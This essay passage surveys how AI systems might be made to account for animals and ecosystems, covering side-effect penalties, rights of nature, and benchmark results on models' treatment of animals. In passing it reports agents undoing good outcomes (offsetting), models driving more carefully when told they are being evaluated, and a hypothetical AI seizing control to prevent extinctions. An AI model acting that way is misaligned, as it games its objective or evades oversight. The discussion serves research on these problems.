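More recent work applies the idea to language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers and adjust the penalty's weight as mistakes occur. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that do one another favours, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. A penalty reduced the rate of harm in these cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%.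 Automatic reports of the errors they had caused helped the agents find safer ways to grant favours. A marsh is also absent when an AI makes its plans, but the AI would get no such reports about damage to the marsh unless somebody installed sensors.

### Where the penalties go wrong

The choice of baseline causes much of the trouble. If the baseline is the world as the AI first found it, the AI has a reason to prevent any irreversible change. In one of Krakovna's simulations, an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. An AI with this baseline might stop herons in a marsh from eating frogs, which Floridi's laws might also require.

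The baseline could instead be what would have happened without the AI. The herons could then eat undisturbed, but the AI might undo the good it had done, which researchers call offsetting. Krakovna and her colleagues rewarded an agent for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Similarly, an AI rewarded for pulling a crane out of the mud might push it back in.

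Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that offsetting can be useful. An AI that opens a door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks over a vase, but it gets no credit for doing so under this baseline. The dam's AI would similarly get no credit for closing a sluice before the marsh drained.

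A penalty on all change also blocks good changes. An AI that found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air would lose points for using it. Lindner and his colleagues also imagine a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It would choose a little toxic waste over a lot of harmless oxygen. They conclude that designers still have to say which side effects are bad. Adjusting the penalty's weight may not help, since a small reduction could take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

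These penalties resemble Floridi's null law, which forbids causing entropy. Relative reachability gives every possible state equal weight, much as he gives every object some minimal worth. But it permits destruction when the task is valuable enough. Korecki's rule against harming the biosphere has a different weakness, because it needs a definition of harm. The penalties avoid needing that definition by treating harm and help alike, which is a weakness of its own.

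Both penalties also depend on how the AI describes the world. If its description lists each crane separately, killing one makes every future containing that crane unreachable, so the AI is penalized, as a biocentrist would want. If it records only the number of cranes, the AI can replace a dead crane with another, which an ecocentrist might accept. If it omits cranes, killing them incurs no penalty. The designers therefore take a position on what has value when they decide what the AI records.

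### From avoiding trivial talk to equal weight

Designers can also name the interests they want to protect. In March 2026 the advocacy group Animal Ethics proposed three levels of concern for sentient beings.

| Level | What the AI must do | What would change in training |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Not trivialise animals' suffering or treat them as objects | Raters would mark down an answer that described factory farming in purely technical terms |
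| Basic | Avoid causing significant suffering when this requires no significant sacrifice | Written principles and safety rules would count avoidable harm to animals as harm |
| Full | Accept significant losses elsewhere to avoid harming any sentient being | The objective would give comparable weight to the interests of all sentient beings |

Companies could introduce any of these levels with the training methods they already use. The minimal level limits only what an AI writes, so a model could speak respectfully of hens and still design a worse cage for them. The basic level is a limit that applies only when respecting it requires little sacrifice. For example, a self-driving car would change its route to spare animals if the burden was minimal. The full level makes non-human interests an aim to be weighed against others, which brings back the problem of how much weight to give an ant's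 interests. Animal Ethics considers this level hard to implement widely at present, mainly because of cultural and institutional resistance.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the basic level. Language models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, they could drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or swerve, which usually used 2 units out of about 200. Some instructions said that the crew's score would include its morality, without defining the word. Five of six reasoning models drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met when the instructions included that line, while all six drove over more than 84% when it was left out.

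Adding four lines about how the tractor worked weakened the vague instruction, raising Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18%. When the instructions said explicitly that the treatment of animals counted, the rate fell to 0.6%. A specific limit therefore worked much better than a general appeal to morality. But the game stopped the tractor and named the animal every time, whereas an AI planning a drainage scheme won't get a prompt about each frog it affects. No such prompt appeared when the models could steal corn from a neighbour, and there the moral instruction made no significant difference to how much they stole.

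### Who speaks for a river?

People already use representatives for those who can't speak for themselves. Barry (2026) notes in *Can the River Debate the Suburb?* that estates act for the dead and trusts for the unborn. In 1651 the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that even a church or a bridge could count as a person if someone had authority to speak for it. *Nature as Legal Person*, published by Political Science Now, applies this idea to rivers.

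Ecuador recognised rights of nature in its 2008 constitution. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with one guardian chosen by the government and one by Māori tribes. Nobody had to show that the river was conscious. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains that the law treats it as a living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori. *Global Patterns and Trends in Rights of Nature Legal Provisions* (Kauffman, 2024) reports that rights of nature laws have multiplied since the mid-2000s. According to International Rivers' *Environmental and Social Organizations Welcome the Introduction of Colombia’s River Rights Bill* (2026), a bill introduced in Colombia in 2026 would turn court rulings on particular rivers into a national system.

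A river's representative could constrain an AI even if nobody had a formula for what is good for the river. The dam's AI might have to show its plans to the river's guardians, who could object, demand changes or go to court. But Melbourne Law School's *How do we speak for nature?* finds it unclear who can represent nature, how they should do it or what the representation is for. A sentientist guardian would speak for the fish and an ecocentrist for the river, so they could disagree about whether to poison invasive carp.

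Korecki suggests that a trained language model with access to the law and to data about an ecosystem might speak for it in legal disputes. He argues that human representatives have interests of their own, and that nobody can be sure how well they represent an ecosystem. The design agency Superflux has built an artistic version of this idea for the River Roding in Essex, using scientific data, government reports and local people's observations. Puttkamer, in *If A River Could Speak…*, describes how it voices the river's "pain" about sewage.

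Korecki's doubt about human representatives applies equally to a language model that speaks for a river. Its developers choose the training data and instructions, so a power company that paid for the model could have it argue for dams on the river's behalf. Unlike a human client who disagrees with a lawyer, the river can't object or hire another representative.

People can check some of what a spokesperson says. If the model predicts that a plan will leave enough oxygen in the water for trout, they can measure the oxygen. Around Bristol, where the city council and twelve other local authorities have adopted a charter recognising the rights of the River Avon, campaigners train volunteer guardians to test for pollution (Dahnoun, *Giving rivers a voice*, 2026). Researchers can also check claims about what animals prefer, for example by offering hens two kinds of floor and seeing which they choose.

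No measurement can show whether a river would accept less water in return for cleaner water, so the best available check on a spokesperson's answer is probably other people. Courts could let rival groups challenge the spokesperson, and the law could require it to publish its instructions and funding. Guardians also draw authority from a community's long relationship with a river, which *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) identifies as a source of many of their special rights and duties. A language model has no such relationship, so it may be better suited to advising guardians than to replacing them.

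### When doing nothing is the disaster

Limits are safer than goals in one important way, because they give an AI no reason to remake the world. An AI that must not kill cranes has no reason to breed them in heated sheds or take over farmland for them. If its designers define the limit badly, it will fail to protect some cranes, but it still won't try to produce more of them.

A limit can still fail badly if the AI's main goal is dangerous. A strong optimiser will keep the marsh at exactly the minimum water level and exploit whatever the limit doesn't mention. A limit on the risk of each action can also allow a large total risk. If each action may carry up to a 0.1% chance of destroying the marsh, then after 1,000 independent actions at that limit, the chance of destroying it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Designers would need to limit the total risk from everything the AI and its copies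 do.

Limits also work poorly where doing nothing is deadly. If an AI controls the fans in a chicken shed and "doing nothing" means leaving them off, tens of thousands of birds could die of heat in an afternoon. A penalty that used doing nothing as its baseline would not count their deaths. Attainable utility preservation could even penalise the AI for running the fans, because running them changes what it can achieve. Designers could use normal ventilation as the baseline instead, but they would need to find a safe default for every task.

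Other disasters happen without any AI. A fungal disease has helped wipe out about 90 species of amphibian. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a later paper by Krakovna's group, makes explicit that an agent's side effects don't include bad results of the default course that the agent didn't cause. An AI with such a limit could let the remaining amphibians die. Someone who believes only in duties not to harm might accept this, but a utilitarian would not, and neither would an ecocentrist who wants people to restore ecosystems.

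Rewriting the limit as "no species may go extinct" would cover the frogs, but it would also turn the limit into a goal. The AI would have to prevent extinctions no matter who caused them, and a powerful AI might conclude that it had to control farming, shipping and everyone who might switch it off. "Do not cause an extinction" doesn't give the AI that reason to seek control, but it also doesn't require the AI to help the frogs.

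A duty to warn people would be a modest compromise. The dam's AI could report that the marsh was drying out and say how much electricity the town would lose by refilling it. It would then have no reason to seize the sluices, though the cranes' survival would depend on the town's decision.

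## How do today's AI systems treat non-humans?

The dam's AI would warn a town about its cranes only if the AI's developers had thought about cranes. Companies' published principles give some idea of whether they think about non-humans, but the results from tests of their models are less consistent than the principles.

### Who gets a mention

In 2021 Andrea Owe and Seth Baum surveyed how far the field of AI ethics treats non-humans as intrinsically valuable. The table shows their results, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

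| What they surveyed | Total | Number with no attention to non-humans |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of AI ethics principles | 84 | 76 |
| Projects to develop artificial general intelligence | 45 | 40 |
| Chapters in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* | 44 | 38 |
| Chapters in the anthology *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 17 | 13 |

AI systems were the only non-humans to get dedicated attention in the two books. Owe (2021), in *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, identifies one exception among the principles, the Montréal Declaration, which requires AI to permit "the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings". Owe suggests going further and making the flourishing of all sentient life and the natural environment the main objective of AI. This would turn a limit on AI into a goal that combines sentientism with ecocentrism.

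In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document in training, to produce examples and to rank the models' responses. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to benefit "the world at large" as well as its users. It treats harm to others as a limit on Claude's work, comparing Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others.

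Anthropic also discusses whether Claude might be a moral patient. In passages quoted by Fortune (2026), the company says it does not want to overstate that possibility or "dismiss it out of hand", and that any experiences Claude has matter to Anthropic. Fortune reports that this position and an internal model welfare team set Anthropic apart from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and Google DeepMind also aims to build AI that benefits humanity. Neither mission mentions other beings, although a company can protect animals without naming them there.

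The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, mentions non-human welfare. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) write in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* that the code identifies it as a systemic risk, but the wording in *AI Act Documents* is weaker. Companies that sign the code agree to draw on a long list of examples when they look for systemic risks, and the list includes "the environment" and "non-human welfare". A company must therefore consider animals, but it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to them. Neither is among the four risks the code specifies for every signatory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

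A systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Helping a farmer design a worse cage for hens might not qualify, since much weaker models could do it. Signatories must report serious harm to the environment within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. That rule doesn't mention animals, though it also covers property, which might include a farmer's hens.

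### Greener than the average German

Every two years, the German government surveys people's attitudes to the environment. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put 17 of the survey's questions to 31 language models and compared the answers with those of 2,552 Germans in 2024. Seven of the questions are about feelings, such as concern about the conditions we are leaving to future generations. The other ten are about what people think, for example how much nature adds to their quality of life.

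Nineteen of the 31 models scored higher than the average German on both sets of questions, and only four scored lower on both. But 22 of the models fell within the range that covers about two thirds of Germans, so most of the models' answers were fairly ordinary. A model's size and country of origin made no clear difference.

The models gave more cautious answers about money. When Kunkel and colleagues asked about the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, most models gave figures between 50 and 200 euros, while the German Environment Agency puts the damage at 300 euros. Eleven models gave figures of about 100 euros or less, roughly in line with the price of European emission permits, which averaged about 73 euros in 2025.

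The models' answers also depended on the role they were assigned and the identity the user claimed. The researchers told some models "You are a CFO" (chief financial officer) or gave them the role of an environmental campaigner. In other runs, the user claimed the identity instead, with "I am a CFO". Models also shifted towards the user's politics, so a high score may reflect the user's supposed identity as much as the model's own tendencies.

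Even a stable high score would not show that a model is ecocentrist, because someone who valued nature only for what it does for people could also worry about future generations and believe that forests improve the quality of life.

### How much mind does an animal have?

A sentientist AI needs to recognise which beings have minds. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, asked three small, openly available models to rate how much mind various things have, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then repeated the questions after two changes to the models. One undid the effect of the safety training that makes models refuse harmful requests. The other used steering, which alters a model's internal processing, to make the models more inclined to claim to be conscious.

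| What the models rated | As released | Safety training undone | Steered | Average of 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Other natural things | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |

As released, the models attributed much less mind to animals than people did, but agreed closely with people about everything else. Kim and colleagues conclude that training models not to claim minds for themselves also makes them attribute less mind to animals. In every condition, the models' ratings of human minds hardly changed, and the models stayed just as good at working out what people in a story believe.

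Steering overcorrected, so that the models attributed more mind to technology than people attribute to animals, and slightly more to animals than to humans. An AI that maximised the welfare of everything it thought had a mind might then devote itself to looking after machines. Undoing the safety training brought the models' rating for animals closest to people's, but it moved the other three ratings further away and left the models willing to help with harmful requests. Much larger models might not respond in the same way.

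### Recognising speciesism without condemning it

Speciesism is discrimination on the basis of species. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) warned that language models would learn it from their training text, much of which plays down animals' mental abilities.

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that the team considered speciesist, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate of "morally wrong" labels, at 53%, and more capable models did not consistently have higher rates. The models labelled 49% of statements about fur morally wrong, compared with 38% about hunting, 30% about leather and 28% about meat, an order that fits Western public opinion.

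Whether 34% is too low depends on whether the statements are wrong, and many people would deny that they are. A model that always condemned wearing leather jackets would be taking one side of a moral dispute in its answers to all users. The test therefore measures how far models agree with critics of speciesism, but it cannot show whether those critics are right.

The same researchers gave seven models questions that psychologists had already asked people. On a scale of speciesist attitudes from 1 to 7, Americans averaged about 3.6 and the models between 1.8 and 3.3. But when asked which of two sinking boats they would save, the models nearly always chose a single person over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. They made this choice more consistently than adults and much more consistently than children.

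In another set of questions, people and models chose whether to give a single dose of medicine to a human or a chimpanzee. People favoured the human in every case. The models showed no preference when the two had equal mental abilities, and five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee when it was more able. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give more weight to mental ability than to species, though the questions may have prompted this by drawing attention to ability. This principle would be dangerous in an AI far more able than any human, because it could justify the AI putting itself first.

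The researchers also asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating animals. The models approved or raised no objection 59% of the time when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

### What models do when they can act

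Most tests of models' attitudes to animals, including the earlier AnimalHarmBench, score only what the models write. Brazilek and colleagues instead gave ten models tools to search for and book holiday activities. In one of the 13 scenarios, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options include a bullfight, a flamenco show and a night tour of the royal palace. The customers never mention animal welfare. The researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the options, and scored each model on 156 requests.

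In a test of ten AI models acting as travel agents, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, avoiding options that exploit animals 64.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did worst, at 19%. An agent that picked at random would avoid these options 65% of the time, but chance is a harsh standard here. The test deliberately makes a harmful option the best match for each request, so an agent that simply gave customers what they asked for would book it. The test does not yet have a baseline from human travel agents.

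In a second version, the instructions said the travel company cared about "the people, animals, and places" its trips affect. The share of bookings that avoided exploitation rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Opus 4.8 reached 94%. The models could clearly identify the harmful options, but most seldom used this ability until the instructions mentioned the company's values.

Results also differed greatly between similar activities. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2%. They tended to avoid an activity more often when animal welfare made up a larger share of the public discussion about it. Thirteen scenarios are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that models repeat familiar criticisms rather than assess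 how much an animal suffers.

HarvestBench, the tractor game, shows how much individual models differ. When Brazilek and colleagues mentioned morality in their instructions to nine models, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 3 of the 712 animals it met, while GPT-4o mini drove over 162 of 164. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which damage the tractor, so the models were able to steer around obstacles. Some drove over animals even when going round them took no extra fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 killed about 17% of the animals when a detour took 1 unit of fuel and about 39% when it took 8.

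All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. If models had no preference, all nine would lean the same way only about 4 times in 1,000. The researchers suspect that models spare farm animals partly because the animals are worth money to someone. GPT-5.6 Sol spared 99% of the animals but also 99% of the hay bales, and its stated reason for sparing the bales was to avoid damaging them. Its good record with animals may therefore reflect general caution more than compassion.

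A good result on one test does not predict a good result on the other. Of the four models with scores on both, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best in the travel test and the worst in the tractor game. In the travel test, a model has to notice a harm that nobody has pointed out, while in the tractor game it is told about the animal and the price and has to make a decision.

### Which theory do the answers resemble?

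None of the four theories fits these results well. Sentientism comes closest, since models that spare animals often give harm to the animal as their reason. But a sentientist would not treat a boar worse than a pig, or show concern for a camel only after newspapers had written about it. Taylor's duties specifically concern wild organisms, and ecocentrists usually care more about wild animals than livestock, so the models' preference for farm animals conflicts with both biocentrism and ecocentrism. These tests would not detect a model that valued a database or a bacterium for its own sake.

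Weak anthropocentrism is a better match. It holds that other things have some value but human interests nearly always come first. The models presumably absorbed this view from the people who wrote their training text. The chimpanzee questions are an exception, because in those the models gave humans no priority just for being human.

But a model can express a view without having it as a goal. An AI with the goal of protecting animals would keep protecting them when its instructions changed. In the tractor game, though, even GPT-5.6 Terra drove over every animal in its way when the instructions left out morality. Claude Haiku 4.5, in its reasoning, called a pig "a living creature" when the instructions mentioned morality and "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" when they did not.

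Models may also behave better because they suspect a test. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 that it was being evaluated, without mentioning animals, it ran over 10% of the animals instead of 19%. The same message made no clear difference to Haiku 4.5. An AI judge checked 3,120 records of the travel test and found no sign that models had recognised it as a test, but a model could have suspected this without writing it down.

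### Does training in compassion last?

If instructions can switch concern for animals on and off, developers might try to instill it more deeply through training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes an attempt with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The researchers trained one copy of the model on nearly 3,000 invented documents, such as research reports, in which considering animals' welfare leads to good results. They trained another on a similar number of questions about animals with compassionate answers. Both copies then received ordinary training unrelated to animals.

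Researchers measured AI systems' concern for animals with ANIMA, a set of 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and imaginary species. Another AI marked the answers on criteria such as whether they considered animals' interests and suggested ways to reduce harm.

| Unrelated training examples added afterwards | Score after learning from documents | Score after learning from questions and answers |
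|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents worked much better at first, but their advantage disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison also favoured the documents because they contained about 27 times as much relevant text. Companies normally use far more than 5,000 examples in the later stages of training, which could erase the effect faster, but they could also use far more documents.

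Documents worked better when they presented compassion for animals as a normal trait of AI assistants. Later training that rewarded good answers weakened their effect much less than later training on examples. In a separate comparison, a model trained on documents about animals also showed more compassion for people than one trained on documents about crowded cities, and this difference survived later training. Another research group found that similar effects on AI behaviour lasted. That group added its documents before the model had learned to act as an assistant, so the order of training may matter.

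The content of the documents could cause a different problem. They consistently link concern for animals with efficiency and innovation, so a model might learn to value kindness to animals only for its practical benefits. It would then have no reason to use extra fuel to drive around a pig.
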